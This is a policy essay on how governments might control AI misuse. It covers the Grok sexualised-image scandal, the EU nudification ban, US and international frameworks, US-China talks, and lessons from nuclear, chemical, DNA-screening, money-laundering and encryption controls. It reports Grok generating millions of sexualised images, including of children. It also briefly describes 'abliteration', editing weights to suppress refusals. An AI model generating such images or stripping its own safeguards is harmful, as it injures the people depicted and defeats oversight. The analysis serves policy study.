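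The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, or 190 a minute, and that 23,000 of those showed children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The figure for children implies that the sample contained only about 100 sexualised images of children, so the true number could plausibly be a fifth higher or lower.

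X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January, but the separate Grok app reportedly kept undressing them. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that by then Indonesia had blocked Grok, France had widened an existing investigation into X, and India had ordered the company to remove unlawful content, punish the users responsible and report on Grok's safeguards. The New York Times also reported investigations in Britain, Malaysia and the United States. But Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) notes that in mid-January Grok was still running in the United States with little government intervention.

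After the Grok scandal, European Union negotiators added a ban on "nudification" apps to a bill that happened to be in progress. The European Commission had proposed the bill, the Digital Omnibus, on 19 November 2025, mainly to simplify the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) reports that the regulation took effect on 27 July. The ban has applied since 2 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

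The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that the ban prohibits putting an AI system on the EU market for the purpose of making sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also prohibits marketing a system without reasonable safety measures to prevent the creation of such material, so it applies to general image generators like Grok. The ban extends to "deployers", but the AI Act's definition of that word excludes purely personal use. Punishing the private user who types the request is therefore still left to national criminal law.

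The ban took effect eleven months after X launched the feature. If Grok had kept up its early January pace, it would have made almost 90 million more sexualised images in the meantime. Public outrage and the threat of regulation probably did more than the ban to stop that. The ban matters more for companies that attract less attention. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh argues that the problem on X goes much further than Grok, and complains that X blocked his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, from researching it.

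### Why nudification was an easy case

Grok posted its pictures in public, so outsiders could count them within weeks. One company ran the model and could change it overnight. Almost nobody has a legitimate reason to make a stranger appear undressed in a photo, so a ban deprives the public of very little. As far as anyone knows, no government wanted the capability for itself.

| | Sexualised images | Biological weapons | Hacking |
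|---|---|---|---|
| When outsiders see the harm | Within days | Perhaps only after an attack | Sometimes months later |
| Honest uses of the same skill | Almost none | Few, but important | Very many |
| Governments that want the capability | None known | Several, by American estimates | Most large ones |

Biology looks more like the Grok case than hacking does. Few people need help with dangerous pathogens, and even governments with secret weapons programmes don't want terrorists to get such weapons. A law could also adapt the European wording, letting companies sell general models but requiring reasonable measures against helping anyone make a biological weapon. For open-weight models, those measures might include filtering the training data, the safeguard most likely to keep working after someone downloads the model.

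The difficulty is getting evidence before the harm occurs. European legislators acted after millions of images had appeared, but waiting for comparable proof about pathogens would mean waiting for an attack. To act earlier, legislators would have to rely on laboratory trials and expert ratings, which a company could dispute much more easily than a picture of a real woman or girl.

Hacking is even harder to limit. A ban on AI that breaks into networks would take tools away from the consultants who protect hospitals, and the governments writing the ban would want an exemption for their own intelligence services. They might agree on narrower rules, such as never attacking hospitals, but those would restrict which targets can be attacked and leave the tools themselves unrestricted.

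### Where the law can act

Laws can apply to the person who gives the instruction, the developer whose model carries it out, or the company that rents out the computing power.

Most of the seriously harmful things people might ask an AI to do are already crimes. The United States' Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, criminalises publishing intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Criminal law works best when there are few offenders and the police can reach them. If the people behind Grok's 3 million images had made ten each, there would be 300,000 suspects in dozens of countries. The rocket-building cell in northern Yemen that used Claude had few members, but they are unlikely to face a court that could try them.

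Rules for developers avoid both problems, because there are few frontier developers and most have offices and bank accounts. The table compares the main rules.

| Rules | Models covered | Main duties | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed to cover models trained with over 10^25 calculations | Test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more |
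| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 calculations; main duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| US federal framework | Closed, state-of-the-art models that pose a national security risk | Let the government review a model for up to 30 days | None |

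The European Union's AI Act has the strictest rules. The code of practice that explains how to comply with them lists chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks among the risks developers must manage. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still binds it, as a voluntary pact would not. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026), so there has been little time to see whether it will use its powers against a large American company.

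California's law relies mainly on disclosure. Its definition of a catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. But the law doesn't set a minimum strength for safeguards, so a company could comply by publishing and following a weak framework.

Thresholds based on computing power also become less effective over time. If the computing needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, then a year later a developer could match a model at California's threshold with about 1.7 × 10^25 calculations. After two years, it would need about 2.8 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold as well. The Commission can designate a smaller model that it judges dangerous enough, but only if someone notices the model first.

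Rules for suppliers of computing power are the least developed. Microsoft is still asking Congress for a general requirement that suppliers check their customers. The American government has acted faster to restrict China. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These restrictions might slow a company training a frontier model, but they would do little to stop a criminal who needs a few chips for a few days.

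### A rulebook the public cannot read

The American framework of August 2026 is unusual because officials have shared its terms with companies but not with the public. President Trump ordered officials in June to create it, and on 4 August they presented it at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) pieces together its contents from people familiar with the meeting and other press reports.

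The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. The June order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count, and allows the government to classify the tests behind that decision. Companies submit models that are almost ready to launch. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the company's own employees can make only limited use of it. This limit would partly address the worry about insiders using a model before anyone else has checked it, though only during the 30-day review.

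Some secrecy is reasonable, because if a test for help with nerve agents were published, attackers would learn what to ask and developers would learn which answers to suppress. But the definitions, the deadlines and the names of the "trusted partners" allowed to use the strongest models early are not weapons secrets. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy nonprofit, said of the framework, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to do the work in public.

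The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models. These include the Chinese releases that most worry U.S. officials, though a voluntary American scheme could hardly have bound their developers. Smaller American developers of open models fear that if customers come to prefer models the government has reviewed, companies that can't submit theirs will lose business, however safe their models are.

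### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, to agree on the Paris Declaration. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia.

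Unlike the White House accord that six companies signed in September, the declaration mentions misuse directly. The signatories promise a common framework for testing frontier models, focusing particularly on "dangerous misuse", including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They agree to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers also promise to build mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control", which excludes downloaded copies.

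Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, even when the harm crosses a border. Otherwise, if an attacker in one country used a model from a second country to shut down a hospital in a third, the hospital might not know whom to sue or where.

The text is much weaker on removed safeguards. Developers acknowledge the risk from "abliteration", which means editing a model's weights to suppress the internal activity that produces refusals. They also agree that it's important to address this risk while keeping the benefits of open-weight models, but they don't promise any specific action. This is a missed opportunity, because Hugging Face signed, and people use its website to share abliterated models. It could have agreed to remove the most dangerous ones, although users could still have shared them elsewhere.

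Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. The Dutch list also includes no Chinese developers, nor xAI, Amazon or Nvidia. The declaration therefore covers two of the leading closed developers but few of the companies whose open-weight models an attacker would choose.

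CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak. It sets no shared limits on risk, so two signatories could test the same model, agree on how dangerous it was and still make opposite decisions about releasing it. On incident reports, the signatories agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The common tests may be the declaration's most useful product, since governments that measure danger in the same way would find it easier to agree on a limit later.

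### Washington and Beijing

An agreement without the United States and China would leave out most of the important AI companies. Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. According to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026), by July China's foreign ministry was referring to an "important consensus" between the two leaders on AI but did not say what it was.

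The American agenda for September was more specific. The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks* reports that Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and had floated asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information. American officials worried about a future Chinese model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos and planned to complain about distillation, two months before Kimi K3.1 Pro was released.

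Officials held their first AI dialogue during trade talks that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the summit that followed, both governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. The two official accounts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, went further and said the leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, The New Indian Express reported in *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

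The summit nevertheless ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the next round to cover methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that neither side had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

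The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November did not settle these questions. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person's involvement.

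China's published account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military agreement. It says Xi called for more communication on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Neither government appears to have published a separate outcome of the November dialogue, so it is unclear whether officials exchanged any testing methods.

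Even a detailed version of the military agreement would do little about dangerous instructions. It is meant to stop an AI from starting a war by itself, but a dangerous instruction comes from a human by definition. If a general orders an AI to attack civilians, a human is still in charge. The talks on testing and incidents are much more relevant, but the governments have said less about them.

### Common enemies and each other

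The American and Chinese governments have good reason to cooperate against terrorists. A pathogen released in Chicago could reach Shanghai within days, and neither government would gain from the attack. If a company in either country noticed a customer trying to make such a pathogen, its government would probably want to warn the other.

Cyberattacks are different because each government suspects the other of ordering some of them. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already used in cyberattacks was for American companies to keep their lead. A government that wants to hide its own hacking also has a reason not to report every criminal attack through a warning channel. Suppose 100 AI-assisted attacks on American companies come from Chinese territory in a year, 90 by criminals and 10 by state agencies. If Beijing reported every criminal attack,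 Washington could infer that the state carried out the other 10. If Beijing reported only half of the criminal attacks, state attacks would be 10 of the 55 unreported, or 18%, and each would be much easier to deny. The United States would have the same reason to withhold some reports of criminal attacks from its own territory.

Governments could also disagree about what counts as "misuse". Chinese rules on generative AI forbid content that incites people to subvert state power, which would include much of what other countries consider ordinary political argument. A joint promise to prevent misuse is safe for dissidents only if it lists particular harms, such as help with biological weapons. A short list would also be easier to agree on.

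Rivalry doesn't necessarily rule out an agreement. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI, and the two governments already cooperate on fentanyl and telephone fraud while fighting over tariffs. But that cooperation mostly restricts criminals and chemical suppliers, whereas a serious agreement on dangerous AI would have to restrict the companies each government is counting on to beat the other.

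### Chips, smugglers and safe havens

Export controls on chips are the most developed way for one government to enforce limits on AI developers abroad. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, is the most advanced AI chip that China can buy with a licence. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of them because they are trying to build their own, and he thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind American ones. Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind. The controls may have kept Chinese models from catching up completely, but they have not kept dangerous capabilities inside the United States.

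Smuggling is part of the explanation. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. At about $31,000 each, that would buy roughly 5,000 H100s, half of what Barnett gives as the minimum for training a frontier model. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, a range wide enough to show how little the authorities knew about where the chips were going.

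Inspectors who missed 5% of the chips might still stop a rival from building the largest data centres, but not an attacker who needs only a few chips to run a finished model.

A developer or cloud company that dislikes one country's rules can also move to another. Large economies have some influence over such companies because they can restrict access to their markets. The EU's nudification ban applies to anyone who puts a system on the European market, wherever they are based, so a firm that wants European customers has to comply. Restricting market access works less well against an anonymous website that takes cryptocurrency, and hardly at all against model weights that are already public. Indonesia could block Grok, but a determined user there could get around the block with software that disguises their location.

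How much a safe haven matters depends on the harm. If a ban makes nudification apps inconvenient to find, most casual users will give up, which will prevent most of the harm. But having to use a foreign website will not deter someone who is willing to spend a year working on a pathogen.

### Countries that fear being cut off

Enforcing limits requires help from countries that don't make frontier models, since they host data centres, factories and attackers. Many of them worry more about losing access to AI than about misuse, and American policy has given them reasons to. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave eighteen close allies preferential access to chips, allowed almost no access for countries under arms embargoes, and capped exports to everyone else. The rule also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. It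 annoyed the allies that faced caps, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May without a replacement, before most of it took effect.

The order that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 alarmed these countries more. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it was the first time a government had enforced export controls against the use of a running model rather than shipments of chips or copies of the weights. The US government published no criteria for the decision and at first made no exception for allies. Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

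Woodward and Rogoyski compare reliance on American AI with reliance on GPS. The United States never switched off GPS for its allies, but the possibility that it might was enough for Europe to build its own system, Galileo. Russia revived its own system and China built another, and together the three efforts cost tens of billions of dollars. Countries that fear losing American AI can respond more cheaply by adopting Chinese open-weight models or paying a local company to train a model.

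Each new developer makes a common limit harder to keep. In the earlier example of well-meaning developers with mistaken estimates, seven developers had about a 70% chance of producing at least one harmful release. If three more countries each paid for a national champion, the chance would rise to 82%. Cutting off allies to contain a capability could therefore spread it, if they responded by funding their own developers. Nor could those allies count on China's open models, because Beijing could restrict future releases, for instance after somebody used one to attack Chinese interests.

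Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access to the best models. These guarantees could also help with enforcement. A country that was sure of access as long as it checked its cloud customers would risk losing that access if it became a safe haven. But it would have to believe the guarantee, and an American framework whose terms its government cannot read gives it little reason to do so.

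## What earlier controls on dangerous technologies achieved

Governments have tried to control other dangerous technologies, with mixed results. In the AI debate, supporters of control often cite nuclear weapons, which few countries have, while opponents cite encryption software, which the United States failed to contain. How well controls worked depended heavily on what governments were trying to control, how easily violations could be detected, and how many people or companies had to comply.

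### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today only nine do. Brookings' *Will Putin's invasion spur nuclear proliferation?* notes that the same nine countries had them thirty years earlier, and that 191 countries have joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the treaty, every member except the five that already had nuclear weapons promises not to acquire them.

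Nuclear inspectors control material more than knowledge. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg of plutonium, or enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, as roughly enough for one. Its inspectors can weigh a country's stock and compare it with the records. Making the material takes a reactor or an enrichment plant, and few governments can build either unnoticed.

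Some states have evaded controls on nuclear weapons. Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. The inspectors uncovered the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The Council for a Livable World, an American arms control group, points out that India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and that North Korea withdrew from it.

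It is also unclear how much credit the controls deserve. According to Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, an essay that draws lessons for AI, the early treaty lacked effective verification, and several countries with active weapons programmes stayed outside it. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Sweden and Switzerland gave up their programmes because of the cost, while Argentina and Brazil gave up theirs as the Cold War ended. Kennedy's forecast may also have been too high. The political scientist Joseph Nye is more confident. He writes in Project Syndicate's *Is Nuclear Proliferation Back?* that nonproliferation "works" when governments make it a priority.

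The burdens of nonproliferation include decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, according to Kapoor and Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because of weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

Limiting nuclear weapons to nine countries is a good result only because governments control the weapons. None of these governments has used one in war since 1945, probably because each fears retaliation. That fear would probably not restrain members of Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves, so limiting the weapons to nine of them would be a failure.

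### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to destroy their chemical weapons. By August 2025 they had destroyed all 72,304 tons they had declared, according to UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute. The United States finished last, in July 2023. Fourteen countries had declared 97 production plants, all now destroyed or converted to peaceful use. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, ranks the convention among the most successful disarmament treaties.

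These figures cover only what governments declared, and declarations can be incomplete. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a programme that inspectors believed was gone by 2016. Inspectors later established that the government had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. Syria had declared 26 sites, but Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026) reports that more than 100 others may have been involved.

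The other members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done so to any member. Newsday reports that they restored those rights in July 2026, after a new government replaced Bashar al-Assad's and showed it was willing to destroy hidden stockpiles. The Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* describes the discovery of one such stockpile. Inspectors got much of this information because Assad's regime fell, and nobody can plan on that happening elsewhere.

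Chemicals are harder to police than uranium because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary industrial uses. Inspectors can verify the destruction of thousands of tons of chemical weapons, but they are much less likely to notice the few kilograms that a group like Aum Shinrikyo would need.

### Synthetic DNA

A company that makes DNA to order is in a similar position to one that runs an AI model. A customer sends a sequence as text, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. Nearly all customers are honest, but a careful supplier compares each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins before making it. If there is a match, the supplier checks whether the customer has a good reason to order that sequence. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares the safeguards on hosted models to this kind of screening.

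Suppliers of synthetic DNA began screening orders voluntarily. In 2006 a journalist from The Guardian had a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a private address, and in 2009 leading companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen orders. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (Berman, 2026) reports that the consortium has 36 members, with about 80% of the world market.

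Somebody who wants dangerous DNA can still go to the other 20%. Screening also costs money, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) warns that companies skipping it gain an advantage over those that screen. The two AI companies in the earlier game faced the same problem.

Suppliers may also promise to screen orders but do it poorly. Esvelt (2024), a biologist at MIT, told a Senate committee that in an FBI-approved test, his team sent 38 suppliers orders they should have questioned, and 36 shipped them.

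Monrad and colleagues (2026), of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, set a tougher goal for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. They want more than 80% of companies to screen orders, whatever their market share, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% screened perfectly, an attacker who tried ten suppliers at random would still have an 89% chance of finding at least one that didn't screen, so they also want to keep attackers from learning which suppliers are lax. That helps most if a refusal puts the attacker at risk. If each refusal had a 50% chance of leading the police to the attacker, the chance of ever getting the DNA would fall to one in three.

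The law is only starting to require screening of synthetic DNA orders. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal life sciences funding will be able to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more genetic letters, verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New machines must block any job that approved screening software hasn't cleared. A government standards agency, NIST, will test the software by trying to get past it. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

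The US policy on synthetic DNA doesn't bind anyone who spends private money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy also leaves out the machines laboratories already own, according to Wang's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese report. NIST may not get enough money to do its part.

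Two bills in Congress have bipartisan support, and NTI wants legislators to combine them into a law that covers every supplier. An open letter of June 2026, reprinted as GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), also asked for mandatory screening, and the heads of the major AI companies signed it. They can easily support a rule that would apply to other firms, but the suppliers' own industry largely supports one too.

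Other countries are mostly further behind. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that British guidance is voluntary, a New Zealand bill has stalled, and a European proposal, expected to pass in 2027, would bring fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue. China and India have no screening rules, though the largest Chinese suppliers have joined the consortium. There is an international technical standard, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that no country has to adopt it.

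Mehta and Hopkins think the United States could do a lot alone. American customers buy 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so a law requiring screening of all their orders could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell there. The estimate of half assumes that foreign suppliers would screen everybody once they had to screen Americans, but some would probably save money by screening only the American orders.

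Nobody is publicly known to have carried out an attack with DNA bought from a supplier. Hardly anyone is known to have tried, so the lack of attacks is weak evidence of how well screening works.

### Money laundering

Banks have been checking customers for longer and on a far larger scale. In 1989 the G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force, and more than 200 countries and territories have since committed to its standards. Banks have to establish who their customers are and who ultimately owns any company they serve, and they have to look for and report suspicious payments. Microsoft's proposed checks on AI customers follow the same pattern.

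International controls on money laundering involve, on paper, about as much coordination as anyone could hope for with AI, but their results are poor. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals launder about $1.6 trillion a year and that the authorities seize or freeze around 0.2% of it, or about $3 billion. Europol later estimated that European Union countries confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits. Both figures are rough, because nobody knows how much criminal money there is, but even if the true share seized or frozen were ten times the United Nations estimate, about 98% of the money would escape seizure or freezing. The figures also leave out crimes that the checks deter and investigations that bank records help to solve.

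One reason is that a criminal's payment usually looks like anyone else's. Another is that a country can adopt the rules without enforcing them. Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion flowed through the accounts of foreign customers at Danske Bank's small branch in Estonia, much of it suspicious. Denmark and Estonia both had laws against money laundering at the time.

The checks also burden honest customers. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 of its members. These banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and sent the government over 640,000 reports. The typical bank heard back from investigators on about 4% of its reports. If that rate applied to all the reports, roughly one alert in 600 led to a follow-up. The banks had a reason to publicise these numbers because they want lighter rules, but the pattern matches the earlier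 arithmetic on false alarms.

Banks that fear a fine may also drop a whole class of customers. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the accounts of many money-transfer firms, including Dahabshiil, which many Somalis abroad used to send money to their families. It was cheaper for the bank to lose the business than to work out which transfers were safe. An AI company that faced heavy penalties might refuse to serve small biology laboratories for the same reason.

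### Encryption and bomb-making instructions

In the early 1990s, American law treated strong encryption software as a weapon for export purposes. Officials feared that criminals and foreign governments would use it to hide their messages. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal investigators pursued a criminal case against him for about three years, then dropped it in 1996 without bringing charges. By then his supporters had published the program's source code as a book. The export rules did not cover books, so people overseas could buy the book, scan the pages and rebuild the program.

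Companies could export only weak encryption, usually limited to a 40-bit key, which has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one such key in eight days by trying possible values on about 120 ordinary computers and workstations. The government also proposed requiring a backdoor in encryption so that officials could always read private messages. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that court rulings and decisions by the executive eventually undid most of the restrictions, and that encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

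US restrictions on exporting strong encryption were meant to keep Americans safe, but they left some Americans easier to attack. In 2015, about 15 years after the government had relaxed the rules, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export-grade encryption, and that an attacker could trick a visitor's browser into using it.

An attempt to ban bomb-making instructions in the United States led to only a narrow law. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put any description of bomb-making on the internet. The Justice Department concluded in a 1997 report that such instructions were already easy to get from libraries and bookshops, and that a broad ban would conflict with the constitutional right to free speech. The version that Congress passed in 1999 applies only to people who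 intend their instructions to help with a violent crime, or who know that the recipient plans one.

That law is still in force, so the effort wasn't a complete failure. But Congress had given up on controlling the information and gone back to punishing people for what they knowingly did with it.

### What the successful controls had in common

| | What governments tried to control | How easy violations were to detect | Who had to comply | Record |
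|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Fairly easy at declared sites, harder at secret ones | Governments, few of them able to build a bomb | Nine nuclear states, against 15 to 25 feared |
| Chemical weapons | Stockpiles, plants and ingredients | Easy for large stockpiles, hard for small or hidden ones | Nearly all governments and their chemical industries | All declared weapons destroyed, but Syria hid and used some |
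| Synthetic DNA | Orders and customers | Fairly easy for a supplier that screens well | Every supplier and every owner of a machine | 36 of 38 suppliers failed a test; no known attack |
| Money laundering | Accounts and payments | Hard | Banks and other firms in over 200 countries and territories | Perhaps 0.2 to 1% of the money seized |
| Encryption | Software | Almost impossible once published | Anyone with a computer | Mostly abandoned by 2000 |
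| Bomb-making instructions | Information | Easy to find, very hard to remove | Anyone who could publish | Narrowed to knowing or intentional help |

Controls worked best on physical things that were hard to make and that few honest people wanted, and worst on things that people could copy for free and that millions had good reasons to use. Powerful governments also cared enough about controlling nuclear weapons to spend decades on it and sometimes go to war, which none would have done over the encryption program PGP. Six cases can't establish which of these conditions mattered most, especially since the nuclear case had nearly all of them.

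Broad agreement did not make controls work when other necessary conditions were missing. Almost every country has rules against money laundering, yet nearly all the laundered money still gets through. DNA screening has much weaker legal backing but a better chance of working, because suppliers can check orders against a list of dangerous sequences, while banks have no such list for payments.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI

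Of the earlier cases, synthetic DNA is the most similar to hosted AI models. Few companies have to comply, and each can see even more than a DNA supplier, because it has the whole conversation and can ask what the customer is trying to do. But dangerous requests are harder to recognize, because a person can phrase the same question in many ways, while a DNA order has to specify the exact sequence. Controls have a fair chance of working for pathogens, which few people have an honest need to ask about. They will probably work less well for hacking, where, as in banking, many legitimate requests resemble harmful ones.

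A government could also go beyond voluntary promises by buying AI only from developers whose safeguards pass an official test, much as federally funded scientists will soon have to buy DNA from certified suppliers. This would affect foreign developers that want to sell to the American government. But it would work only if the government wanted strict safeguards in the AI it buys, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about removing restrictions.

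Models that anyone can download are much more like encryption software, because copies are free, hard to detect and mostly held by honest people. An American ban on publishing model weights would probably face a free-speech challenge, as the encryption rules did. A law modelled on the 1999 statute would avoid much of that problem, but it would seldom apply to developers, who publish to everyone and rarely know what any one person is planning. It could apply to someone who removes a model's refusals for a friend he knows is preparing an attack.

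Frontier models are easier to control than PGP in one respect, because training one takes a rich company, whereas Zimmermann could write PGP by himself. Until the company publishes the model, governments have only a few builders to deal with, as they do with nuclear weapons. After that, they are in the same position as the officials who tried to contain PGP.

The chips used to train AI are its nearest equivalent to enriched uranium. Toner objects to relying on them because the number needed for a given ability keeps falling. Smuggled chips are also harder to spot than weapons-grade uranium, which has so few civilian buyers that any unexplained shipment is suspicious. Companies buy AI chips by the million for ordinary business, so a smuggler's order can look like any other.

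Nuclear controls also had the threat of force behind them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to deter rivals from building a dominant AI in a similar way, by threatening to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. Such a threat might restrain a government with a large training cluster, but not someone who runs a downloaded model on a single rented server.
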